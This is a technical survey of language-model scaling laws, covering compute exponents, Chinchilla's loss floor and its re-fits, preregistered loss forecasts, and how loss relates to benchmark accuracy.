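GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023) are OpenAI models, Chinchilla (2022) is a DeepMind model, and DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company. In 2024, Porian and colleagues investigated why OpenAI and DeepMind had disagreed about the best model size. DiLoCo is a method for training one model on several groups of machines that work partly on their own. CompleteP is a set of rules for adjusting initial weights and learning rates as models grow, and Muon is an optimizer.

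Not all of these teams reported a compute exponent. The survey's values for GPT-4, DeepSeek, and Porian and colleagues are readings from published graphs. The survey also marks Muon's values as extracted, although they came from a table. For DiLoCo, it converts a parameter exponent of 0.095 to a compute exponent by assuming that data grows in proportion to model size, which halves the exponent.

GPT-3's result is the strongest support for the 2020 exponent. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 160 times the compute of the earlier study's largest runs, and the exponent changed only from 0.050 to 0.048. Excluding GPT-4, the exponents in the table range from 0.043 to 0.056, but the compute multiples needed to cut error tenfold differ by more than five powers of ten.

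Some of that spread comes from how compute is counted. The survey fitted the same training runs with three different formulas for compute. Counting only the non-embedding parameters, as OpenAI did in 2020, gave an exponent of 0.043. Adding the compute used by attention gave 0.045, and including the embeddings gave 0.048. Embeddings make up a larger share of small models, so including them moves small models further to the right on the graph than large ones and makes the curve steeper. The choice of formula alone changes the multiple of compute needed to cut error tenfold by a factor of more than 250.

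### Why it has stayed near 0.05

Better optimizers have mostly lowered the constant. Models trained with Muon need 1.3 to 1.4 times less compute to reach the same loss as models trained with AdamW, the standard optimizer, but the two curves are almost parallel. On a curve with an exponent of 0.05, a 1.4-fold saving in compute lowers the loss by only 1.7% at a given budget. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* introduces an optimizer that saves up to 40% of compute, but it also reports nearly identical large-scale slopes for all five optimizers it compares. CompleteP may be an exception, with an exponent of 0.056 compared with 0.051 for the standard rules.

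The kind of text has also had little effect on the exponent, at least within the range researchers have tried. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other web pages. Loss on these texts fell with nearly the same parameter exponent as on WebText2, but was higher by a roughly constant amount. Most later data sets also consist largely of web pages, so their agreement is weak evidence about very different kinds of text. The shape of the network mattered little too. In the 2020 study, a wide model with six layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrow one with 48.

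The agreement may also come partly from the fitting method. If loss has a floor, an exponent fitted to total loss gives only the slope over the range measured, and teams that train similar models on similar text will measure similar slopes even if the true curve bends. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving out the floor can easily understate an exponent by more than a factor of two. If the exponent for the reducible loss, the part above the floor, were 0.1 rather than 0.05, cutting that loss tenfold would take 10^10 times more compute instead of 10^20.

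GPT-4's exponent of 0.067 implies a compute multiple about 100,000 times smaller than the one from OpenAI's 2020 result. But the straight line that gives this exponent explains only 96% of the variance, a weak fit for a scaling curve, while a curve with a floor explains 99.99%. The published graph covers ten powers of ten in compute and shows the loss on OpenAI's own code. Code has strict syntax and many repeated patterns, so its curve may well differ from that of ordinary web text. The exponent is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 learned from web text more efficiently than earlier models did.

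### How far forecasts have held

The best test of a scaling curve is to forecast the loss of a larger model and then train it. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, accurately predicting the model's final loss on OpenAI's internal code. It fitted a formula that included a minimum loss to results from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

Will Held and Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, published a more transparent test in 2026 under the title *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*. They trained a series of models called Delphi, starting at 3 × 10^18 FLOP, with several model sizes at each level of compute. They used the smaller runs to forecast the final loss of the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters and took 10^23 FLOP to train, and registered the forecast in advance. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the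 documentation for one of the smaller models, the forecast was within 0.2% of the result and needed 300 times less compute than the largest run.

Marin then registered a predicted loss of 2.252 for a model with a different design, a mixture of experts that uses only 16 billion of its 129 billion parameters for any one token (Liang 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The finished model's loss was lower than predicted.

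Such forecasts also work outside language. In *Predict before you train* (2026), researchers fitted a curve to the losses of models trained on particle-physics data with up to 3 × 10^18 FLOP. They then trained five more models with up to 113 times as much compute, and each model's loss was within 0.7% of the curve's prediction.

Scaling fits depend on careful tuning, especially when the models are small, and on the range of runs included. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that rigorously tuned models follow scaling laws even at a few million parameters, but that extrapolating from them requires care. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page about further training of the Delphi models, lets readers remove the largest runs from the fit. Doing so makes the forecasts for 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP worse, and removing enough runs makes the fit collapse.

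These tests cover two to four powers of ten in compute, while a tenfold cut in loss at an exponent of 0.05 requires twenty. At that exponent, 300 times more compute lowers the loss by 25%, and 10,000 times more lowers it by 37%. Starting from Delphi's largest run, a tenfold cut would take 10^43 FLOP. By the estimate quoted earlier, all the AI hardware that existed in 2023 would need more than 30 trillion years to perform that many operations.

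Whether the curve keeps its shape is a greater source of uncertainty than the precision of the forecasts. If the curve were a single power law, a 0.2% error over a 300-fold range would mean an error of about 0.0004 in the exponent, which would change the compute multiple by less than 50%. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* fits its AdamW runs both with a single power law and with a sum of two power laws and a small floor. In the sum, the steep term, with an exponent of 0.21, matters mostly for small models, and the shallow term, with an exponent of 0.03, dominates for large ones. The sum explains more than 99.99% of the variance, compared with 99.3% for the single power law, which has an exponent of 0.048. Cutting the largest model's loss tenfold would take 7 × 10^20 times more compute under the single power law and about 10^40 times more under the sum.

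### Half the loss is not half the wrong guesses

An accurate forecast of the loss doesn't determine how often the model's first guess at the next word will be wrong. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the right word, so replacing every p with its square root halves the loss exactly. But the first guess is right only if the right word has a higher probability than any other word, and raising its probability doesn't always change which word ranks first.

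Suppose a text has five easy words, which the model ranks first, and five hard ones, for which it ranks some other word first.

| | Probability of each easy word | Probability of each hard word | Loss | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 64% | 4% | 1.83 | 5 of 10 |
| After | 80% | 20% | 0.92 | 5 of 10 |

The loss has halved, but the model still gets all five hard words wrong if it assigns some other word a probability of, say, 50% each time. Error can also fall sharply while the loss barely changes. If a model always assigns 49% to the right word and 51% to one wrong word, every guess is wrong. Swapping the two probabilities makes every guess right but lowers the loss by only 6%, from 0.71 to 0.67.

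In real models, wrong guesses have fallen more slowly than loss. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) reports both measures for open models tested on the same text. Between a model with 125 million parameters and one with 6 billion, loss fell 25%, from 3.38 to 2.52, while the share of wrong first guesses fell 19%, from 51.7% to 42.0%. The loss figures have wide error bars, but more precise results on the models' training text show a similar gap, with loss falling 28% and wrong guesses 19%. If the relation held at lower losses, halving the loss would remove less than 40% of the wrong guesses. Many of these errors reflect how unpredictable text is, since human players in the same study guessed wrongly 71% of the time.

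In *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025) split the loss into three parts. One, which they call error-entropy, depends only on how highly the model ranks the right token, while the other two also depend on the probabilities it assigns. They report that only error-entropy follows a robust power law in model size across 32 models. Its share of the loss shrinks as models grow, and they propose that this is why total loss falls more slowly than expected in very large models.

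The evidence that error-entropy follows a cleaner power law than total loss is modest. With all the models pooled, a power law explains 86% of the variance in error-entropy on Wikipedia text, compared with 84% for total loss, and within some model families total loss fits better. Error-entropy also measures how widely the right token's rank varies, not how often the model guesses wrongly. A model that always ranked the right token second would have an error-entropy of zero but would guess wrongly every time.

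The Delphi models show a similar gap on a practical task. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the largest model solved 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the accuracy of models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the largest model's compute, underestimated this score by 12 percentage points.

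## Chinchilla and the floor under language-model loss

The fits that gave compute exponents near 0.05 assumed that language-model loss can fall to zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, dropped that assumption and estimated a floor of 1.69. Their formula gives a compute exponent of about 0.154 for the loss above the floor, so cutting that part tenfold takes about 3 million times more compute instead of 10^20 times more. The two exponents describe almost the same measurements, but the lower one is the slope of total loss and the higher one is the slope of the part above 1.69.

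### Over 400 models and one formula

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind wanted to know how best to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had advised developers with ten times more compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann's team attributed part of this advice to the learning rate, which developers lower gradually during training. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every model, so the learning rate was still too high when they measured losses partway through a run. Those losses were worse than a properly scheduled short run would have reached.

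Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and matched the schedule to the length of each run. They then estimated the best division of compute in three ways. First they picked out the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute. Next they varied the model size at nine fixed budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Finally they fitted a single formula to the final losses from both sets of runs:

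L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. (Before rounding, the exponents are 0.3392 and 0.2849, and the calculations below use those.) E is the floor, meaning the loss of an ideal predictor. The second term is the extra loss of a model too small to represent that predictor, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

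All three methods implied that model size and the amount of training text should grow at roughly equal rates. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The formula gives an extra loss from limited size of 0.05 for Gopher and 0.09 for Chinchilla, and an extra loss from limited data of 0.22 for Gopher and 0.14 for Chinchilla, so the total predicted loss falls from 1.97 to 1.92. In practice, Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large public collection of text.

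### Deriving the compute exponent

The formula has one exponent for parameters and one for data, but a developer pays for both. Suppose the developer makes the model 1% larger and the training text 1% shorter, which leaves C ≈ 6·N·D unchanged. The model term falls by α% of itself and the data term rises by β% of itself. At the best division these two changes cancel:

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β.

The two terms therefore fall in a fixed ratio as compute grows. As in Lu's analysis, this gives the reducible loss a compute exponent of αβ/(α+β), which is about 0.154 for exponents of 0.34 and 0.28. Cutting the reducible loss tenfold takes nearly 900 times more parameters and 3,200 times more tokens, which multiply to about 3 million times more compute.

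Hoffmann and colleagues noted that theory suggests values of 0.5 for both exponents, at least for simple networks and under favourable conditions. The compute exponent would then be 0.25, and cutting the loss above the floor tenfold would take 10,000 times as much compute. They encouraged developers to look for models and training methods that would raise the exponents.

### Starting from a loss of 2.00

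Under the fitted formula, a model reaches a total loss of 2.00 with roughly 16 billion parameters, 800 billion tokens and 8 × 10^22 FLOP. The reducible part of that loss is 0.31. Cutting that part tenfold, to 0.031, takes about 3 million times more compute and leaves the total at 1.72. The training run would need about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which by Barnett's 2023 estimate is most of what all the world's AI hardware could have performed in a year.

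A tenfold cut in reducible loss therefore lowers total loss by 14%. A model with a reducible loss of 0.31 typically gives the actual next token 73% of the probability that an ideal predictor would give it, and after the cut it gives 97%. But even the ideal predictor typically gives that token a probability of only 18%, so the model's probability rises from 13.5% to just under 18%. A second tenfold cut would take another 3-million-fold increase in compute and lower total loss by less than 0.03.

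If the formula is right, the total loss can't be cut tenfold, to 0.20, because 0.20 is far below the floor. A tenfold cut is impossible even starting from blind guessing. Chinchilla's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so a model that gives every token the same probability has a loss of 10.4, and a tenth of that, 1.04, is also below the floor.

### Why 0.154 and 0.05 fit the same curve

The local slope of total loss is the exponent times the reducible share of the loss, because the floor stays put while the rest shrinks. For Chinchilla, it is

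0.154·(L − E)/L.

At a loss of 2.5, this is 0.154 × 0.81/2.5, or 0.050. The table shows how the slope changes as the loss approaches the floor. The last column gives the forecast from mistaking the local slope for the true exponent and assuming no floor.

| Total loss | Reducible loss | Local slope | Forecast multiple to cut total loss tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.31 | 0.067 | 7 × 10^14 |
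| 2.5 | 0.81 | 0.050 | 10^20 |
| 2.0 | 0.31 | 0.024 | 10^42 |
| 1.8 | 0.11 | 0.009 | 10^106 |

Under this formula, no amount of compute would cut the total loss tenfold, so every forecast in the last column is wrong. Cutting the reducible loss tenfold takes 3 million times more compute in every row.

Between the smallest and largest of DeepMind's nine budgets, the formula's best loss falls from 3.02 to 2.20. A straight line through those two points on logarithmic axes has a slope of 0.051 and differs from the curve by only about 2.5% in the middle. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reports that a power law without a floor, fitted to Chinchilla's data, gives an exponent of about 0.05, and attributes the gap between 0.05 and 0.154 to the missing floor.

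The explanation fits GPT-3 less well. On Chinchilla's curve, the average slope from the compute of Kaplan and colleagues' largest runs to that of GPT-3 would be only about 0.03. Yet OpenAI's exponent for the whole curve fell only from 0.050 to 0.048. The loss on GPT-3's text may have a lower floor, or the many smaller models in the fit may have obscured a flattening at the highest compute.

### Re-fitting the same runs

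DeepMind published its losses only as coloured dots on a graph. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the runs from the dots' positions and colours and refitted the formula. They left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were unusually high.

Their fit differed from DeepMind's for two reasons. The published data exponent of 0.28 was rounded, and at 100 billion tokens the rounding alone makes the data term about 13% too large. More importantly, DeepMind's fitting program stopped before it reached the best solution. The team had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the values small enough to trigger the program's stopping rule too soon. The early stop also made the published confidence intervals far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that intervals that narrow would have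 required about 600,000 training runs.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to other DeepMind runs, trained on the C4 collection of web pages, and forced the two exponents to be equal. The table compares the results.

| Fit | Floor | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Compute exponent | Multiple to cut reducible loss tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.155 | 3 million |
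| Besiroglu and colleagues, 240 runs | 1.82 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 | 400,000 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, all 245 runs | 1.89 | 0.345 | 0.452 | 0.196 | 130,000 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, C4 | 1.87 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.176 | 470,000 |

The re-fit with 240 runs describes DeepMind's data better than the original formula does. It fits the recovered losses more closely and implies about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla and found with its other two methods. The original formula implies about 70. But the re-fit's exponents have standard errors of 0.02 each. Raising both by one standard error would reduce the compute multiple to about 200,000, while lowering both would increase it to about 900,000.

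Among the three fits to Chinchilla's data, those with a higher floor also have a larger compute exponent, because the loss must fall more steeply toward a higher floor to match the same measurements. The original curve and the 240-run re-fit differ by less than 1% across DeepMind's nine compute budgets, but they diverge at larger budgets. Reaching a loss of 1.80 would take about 7 × 10^25 FLOP on the original curve, while no amount of compute would be enough on the re-fitted curve, because its floor is above 1.80.

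The choice of formula is another source of uncertainty. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fitted the recovered runs with a small neural network, which can follow almost any curve. The network's average error on runs left out of the fit was about half that of Chinchilla's formula. The network's fit gave a compute exponent of 0.16, which implies a compute multiple of about 2 million instead of 400,000. When the paper fitted each model size separately, most data exponents fell between 0.3 and 0.6, although the formula assumes one exponent for all sizes.

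### Counting parameters

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that DeepMind's listed parameter counts don't match those calculated from the listed network dimensions with a standard formula. The counts differ by 7.4% on average and by as much as 15.2%. They repeated the fit with DeepMind's counts, with the standard formula, and with a modified formula that matches most of DeepMind's counts. None of the five fitted numbers changed significantly, so the re-fitted multiple of about 400,000 holds whichever counts are right.

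They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the constant A but hardly affected the exponents. Adding a fixed number to every count had a much larger effect, because it changes small models' counts proportionally more than large ones'. As the added number went from minus 40 million to plus 40 million, the parameter exponent rose from 0.199 to 0.481 and the floor from 1.565 to 1.897. The data exponent stayed within its error bars. If it was about 0.37 throughout, the compute multiple fell from about 60 million to 65,000.

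These are extreme distortions, since the smallest model had only 42 million parameters. But leaving out the embedding tables has a similar effect. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an analysis by Pearce and Song in which including the embeddings raised the parameter exponent from 0.135 to 0.366. With the higher exponent, a tenfold cut takes about 540 times as many parameters, rather than 26 million times as many.

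Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that Chinchilla's results are robust, and the evidence is good for their main question, how many tokens to use per parameter. The compute multiple is much less robust, because an error that barely changes the recommended ratio can change the multiple severalfold.

### How the assumed floor changes the exponent

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* shows the same problem in a new set of runs. Its team trained transformers of up to 2.6 billion parameters on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, with about 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted loss against compute with a single power law plus a floor, and repeated the fit with different upper limits on the floor. The last two rows of the table instead change how compute is counted.

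| Fitting choice | Fitted floor | Compute exponent | Multiple to cut reducible loss tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor at most 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.048 | 7 × 10^20 |
| Floor at most 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.050 | 10^20 |
| Floor at most 1 | 0.37 | 0.055 | 2 × 10^18 |
| Floor at most 2 | 0.89 | 0.068 | 5 × 10^14 |
| Floor at most 95% of the lowest loss | 1.05 | 0.074 | 3 × 10^13 |
| Same limit, compute without embeddings but with attention | 1.01 | 0.069 | 3 × 10^14 |
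| Same limit, compute without embeddings or attention | 0.98 | 0.065 | 2 × 10^15 |

The fitted floor is well below its upper limit in every row, so changing the limit would make no difference if the data determined the floor. The limit does change the fit, which suggests that many combinations of floor and exponent fit almost equally well, and that the fitting program stops at a different one each time. The runs determine the local slope quite well, but not the exponent above the floor. At the largest model's loss of about 2.5, the local slope is 0.048 in the first row and 0.043 in the fifth.

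In the paper's fit to GPT-4's curve, including a floor of 0.92 bits per word raises the exponent from 0.067 to 0.120. Cutting the reducible loss tenfold then takes 2 × 10^8 times as much compute, whereas an exponent of 0.067 implies 8 × 10^14 times as much to cut the total loss tenfold. The paper calls 0.120 consistent with Chinchilla's 0.154, but Chinchilla's exponent implies a compute multiple about 70 times smaller.

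Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured this kind of uncertainty. They took four published sets of runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data and the Delphi models, and fitted Chinchilla's formula to each by the usual method. Then they searched for other values of the five fitted numbers that matched the runs at least as well, and compared the forecasts at 300 times the largest training compute. The most and least optimistic forecasts of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set.

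Some of that spread arises because the usual method doesn't always find the best fit. In a synthetic example, however, two fits within 1% of the best possible score still differed 75-fold. All these forecasts extend only two and a half orders of magnitude past the data, while a tenfold cut in reducible loss requires more than five.

### Two slopes instead of one

One power law and a floor may also be too simple a shape. The sum of two power laws in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* has the form

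L = a + b·C^(−c) + e·C^(−f).

For the models trained with AdamW, the steep exponent c is 0.21 and the gradual exponent f is 0.03. Cutting the steep term tenfold by itself would therefore take about 60,000 times more compute, and cutting the gradual term tenfold by itself would take 2 × 10^33 times more. The floor, a, is only 0.106.

Between the smallest and largest runs, the steep term falls from about 1.07 to 0.13, the gradual term from 3.1 to 2.3, and the local slope of total loss from about 0.075 to 0.038. A fit with a single power law has to include part of the gradual term in its floor, which may be why it gives a floor of 1.05 rather than 0.106.

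The two-part curve fits better than a single power law plus a floor, but its two extra parameters would improve the fit even if the added term meant nothing. The fitted exponents also depend on how compute is counted. Leaving out the embeddings lowered the steep exponent to 0.125 and raised the gradual one to 0.034, so the compute multiples needed to cut each term tenfold became 10^8 and about 3 × 10^29.

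Hoffmann and colleagues had seen a bend in their own results but left it out of their formula. When they fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last third of the best runs, ordered by compute, the lines gave different projections. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) later found that the formula describes the whole Chinchilla data set well, but predicts the larger runs poorly when fitted only to the smaller ones. The errors grew with the gap in compute between the two groups. The accurate Delphi forecast shows that predictions from well-tuned runs can be more accurate over a 300-fold range, but it does not show that the formula would hold over a 3-million-fold range.

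### What the floor is

Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted E as the "entropy of natural text", the uncertainty about the next token that remains even for an ideal predictor. If a text recorded flips of a fair coin, a perfect model would give heads and tails 50% each and still have a loss of 0.69. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states that, in general, the loss exactly equals the entropy of the next token given the context plus a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. This measure is zero only for a perfect model.

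The entropy in this identity depends on how much context the model gets, and more context can only lower it on average. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) assumes that the entropy falls as a power law in context length. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* cites an estimate of about 0.12 for the exponent, so ten times as much context lowers the entropy by about 24%. Chinchilla's 1.69 is therefore not a limit for models that use much longer contexts.

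The floor also depends on the kind of text and on how the tokenizer divides it. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) fitted how the loss of existing models falls as they see more context, and estimated the limit the loss approaches. For the open model OLMo, the limit was 0.69 bits per character on Wikipedia, 0.72 on C4 and 1.20 on poetry. On C4, the limits of four different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.84. DCLM had the lowest limit per character but the highest per token, because longer tokens are harder to guess. Floors per token are therefore not directly comparable between models with different tokenizers.

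Differences between models on the same text can't come from the text, so a fitted floor partly reflects the limits of the model family. In an extreme case, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* trained two-layer transformers with at most 100 tokens of context and fitted Chinchilla's formula to their losses. The fit gave a floor of 2.80 and a compute exponent of 0.21, so cutting the reducible loss tenfold would take only about 50,000 times more compute. Much of that floor comes from the shallow design and short context, and deeper models with more context could get below it. The paper also questions whether natural language has a single true entropy, since nobody can write down the process that generates it.

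The choice of formula can even bring the estimated floor close to zero. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted models trained on program code with Chinchilla's formula, which gave a large floor, and with a newer one called Farseer, which gave a floor near zero. The paper supports the lower figure by arguing that a context of several thousand tokens almost never occurs twice in a finite collection, so each context has only one continuation there. This is true of the training text, but it describes only what a model could memorise. New text remains uncertain because a programmer may choose between several reasonable next lines.

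The loss of any existing model is an upper bound on the floor, because no model can on average beat an ideal predictor with the same context. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compared recent open models on text in blocks of 512 bytes. The best, Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638 bits per byte, while extrapolation from a series of models gave a floor of 0.593. If that extrapolation is right, the reducible part of Kimi-K2-Base's loss is only 0.045 bits per byte, or 7%. If the true floor is 0.5, the reducible part is three times as large. The upper bound of 0.638 is consistent with either floor.

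## Wrong answers on benchmarks measured directly against training compute

A loss exponent, with or without a floor, doesn't directly give the compute needed to cut wrong answers tenfold, because it describes loss rather than wrong answers. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) fitted accuracy directly against training compute. They used 130 training runs and tested the resulting language models on twelve benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). On their fitted curves, going from 90% to 99% accuracy takes from about 550 times to about 80 million times more compute, depending on the benchmark. Only one of the twelve curves reaches 90% within the range of compute they tested, and none reaches 99%.

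### A power law for the logarithm of accuracy

The largest model had 17.6 billion parameters and trained on 357 billion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Three-quarters of the text came from web pages, and the rest was code and worked mathematics. For the main fits, the team used models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

An ordinary power law for accuracy would have to rise fastest at the start. On several benchmarks, accuracy instead rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The logarithm of accuracy was easier to describe:

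−ln Q = A/C^α,

where Q is the share of correct answers and C is training compute.

When accuracy Q is high, −ln Q is close to the error rate e, since −ln(1 − e) equals e + e²/2 plus smaller terms. It is 0.105 at 90% accuracy and 0.01005 at 99%. The exponent α is therefore approximately the exponent for the error rate, and going from 90% to 99% takes about 10.5^(1/α) times as much compute, rather than the usual 10^(1/α).

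At low accuracy, the error rate falls more slowly than α suggests. The formula gives a local slope of 0.26α at 10% accuracy and 0.69α at 50%, so the error curve gets steeper as models improve, whereas a curve with a floor gets flatter. With an α of 0.37, the highest of the twelve, the slope measured around 50% accuracy would be 0.26. If that slope held, cutting wrong answers from 50% to 5% would take about 7,400 times as much compute, compared with about 1,100 times if the curve steepens as the formula predicts.

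Multiple-choice tests need a correction, because a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right. Krajewski and colleagues replaced Q with

Q′ = (Q − G)/(1 − G),

where G is the accuracy of guessing, which they estimated for several benchmarks from ten very small models. On a test with two options per question, 90% becomes 80% and 99% becomes 98%. The corrected error still falls tenfold, so the correction hardly changes the multiple for a given α. It matters mainly for estimating α, since without it the formula would have accuracy start from zero.

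### The exponents for twelve benchmarks

The paper's appendix lists fitted coefficients of 7 to 19 under the heading "alpha", but these can't be exponents in the formula above. The exponents below assume that this column holds ln A and the column headed "A" holds e^(−α), because the curves then pass close to the accuracies implied by the paper's error figures. The third column compares the compute at which each curve reaches 90% with the compute of the largest run.

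| Benchmark | Exponent α | Compute at 90%, relative to the largest run | Multiple from 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.37 | 57 times | 550 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 0.29 | 4 times | 3,800 |
| SciQ, science questions | 0.27 | within the tested range | 7,500 |
| Winogrande, working out what a pronoun refers to | 0.23 | 95 times | 42,000 |
| TriviaQA, trivia | 0.21 | 10,000 times | 87,000 |
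| ARC-Challenge, harder science questions | 0.19 | 15,000 times | 320,000 |
| ARC-Easy, easier science questions | 0.18 | 85 times | 400,000 |
| LAMBADA, the last word of a passage | 0.18 | 70 times | 400,000 |
| HumanEval, short programs | 0.18 | 160,000 times | 670,000 |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 0.15 | 37 times | 6 million |
| LBPP, harder programs | 0.14 | 2 billion times | 24 million |
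| WebQS, short factual questions | 0.13 | 300 million times | 80 million |

Every multiple in the last column is an extrapolation. SciQ requires the least, but its curve still reaches 99% only at about 350 times the compute of the largest run. For LBPP and WebQS, even the 90% starting point is eight or nine powers of ten beyond the tested compute.

The paper also fits −ln Q with separate exponents for parameters and data, as in Chinchilla's formula, which offers a check on these results. Combining the two exponents as for Chinchilla gives similar compute exponents for most benchmarks. The largest disagreement is for PIQA, whose exponent is 0.136 instead of 0.154, which raises its compute multiple from 6 million to 50 million. The exponents are thus precise enough to separate GSM8K from PIQA, but for benchmarks with small exponents they give the multiple only to within a factor of about ten.

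The results also depend on the training data. Models trained on C4, without the added code and mathematics, did no better than chance on the coding and mathematics benchmarks. GSM8K's steep exponent therefore applies to a particular mixture of text, and to training that consists only of predicting the next token. With further training, the best current models have near-perfect accuracy on school mathematics and code generation, according to *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*.

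### Forecasting larger models

To test the formula, Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions missed by 2.0 percentage points on average. The average miss ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ to 5.6 points on GSM8K, where forecasts for the Delphi models were also badly wrong. A more flexible curve with four extra fitted parameters missed by 2.5 points on average.

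A forecast error of two percentage points is good for a model that scores 60%, but poor near the top of the scale, where a model forecast to score 99% that actually scores 97% gives three times as many wrong answers as forecast. The test also covers less than a tenfold range of compute, while even the steepest of the twelve exponents requires about 500 times as much compute (2.7 powers of ten) to cut error tenfold.

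OpenAI had made a similar forecast for GPT-4. According to Krajewski and colleagues, the company fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval, using models trained with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and extrapolated. The average followed the curve, but accuracy on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale.

Coding benchmarks also allow a model several attempts, with a set of tests to pick out a program that works. A model tends to fail the same problems repeatedly, so a second attempt helps less than it would if attempts were independent. Two independent attempts would raise accuracy from 90% to 99%, with twice the computation per question and no additional training. On HumanEval, −ln of the pass rate fell roughly as a power law in the number of attempts, and it fell faster for models with more training compute. Using several attempts also requires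 a reliable way to recognise a correct answer.

### From compute to loss to accuracy

Most earlier forecasts of benchmark scores went in two steps. Researchers first predicted a model's loss from its training compute, and then converted the loss into accuracy with a second curve fitted to existing models. For Llama 3, Meta predicted the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions and used an S-shaped curve for the second step. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give the form that Gadre and colleagues used in 2024:

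y = a·e^(c·x) + b,

where y is the benchmark score, x is the loss, and a, b and c are fitted numbers.

The second curve explains how a slow fall in loss can go with a fast fall in wrong answers. Take the simplest S-shaped curve,

Q = 1/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀))),

where L is the loss, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is 50%, and k sets the steepness. Dividing the error rate by the accuracy gives e^(k(L − L₀)), so each fixed reduction in loss divides the odds of a wrong answer by a fixed factor. Going from 90% to 99% cuts those odds from 1 in 9 to 1 in 99, a factor of 11. If k is 12, a number chosen only for illustration, the loss has to fall by 0.20.

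If loss follows Chinchilla's fitted curve, lowering it from 2.00 to 1.80 takes about 800 times more compute. That 10% reduction in loss removes nine-tenths of the wrong answers. Under the same mapping from loss to error, another tenfold cut would require a loss of about 1.61, which no amount of compute could reach because the curve has a floor of 1.69.

The two-step method did worse than the direct formula in Krajewski and colleagues' comparison. Its predictions missed by an average of 4.4 points with a straight line for the second step and 4.7 points with an S-shaped curve, compared with 1.5 points for the direct formula. The second step itself worked well, since loss and accuracy were closely related across the models they had measured. The team attributes the larger misses to small errors in the predicted loss, which grow when the second curve turns loss into accuracy.

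Multiple-choice tests add another difficulty, because accuracy depends on how the right option compares with a few particular wrong ones, and the loss on the right answer contains no information about those. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025) traced this problem across five model families and twelve benchmarks. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 30% to 40%, and that of one wrong option from 25% to 45%. The loss on the right answer improves from 1.20 to 0.92, but the model now chooses the wrong option.

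### How often the relation breaks down

Lourie and colleagues plotted scores on each of the 46 tasks from Gadre and colleagues' experiments against the loss. Only 18 (39%) improved in the smooth way the formula assumes. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss fell, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly after a long flat stretch, or were too noisy or showed too little trend to forecast.

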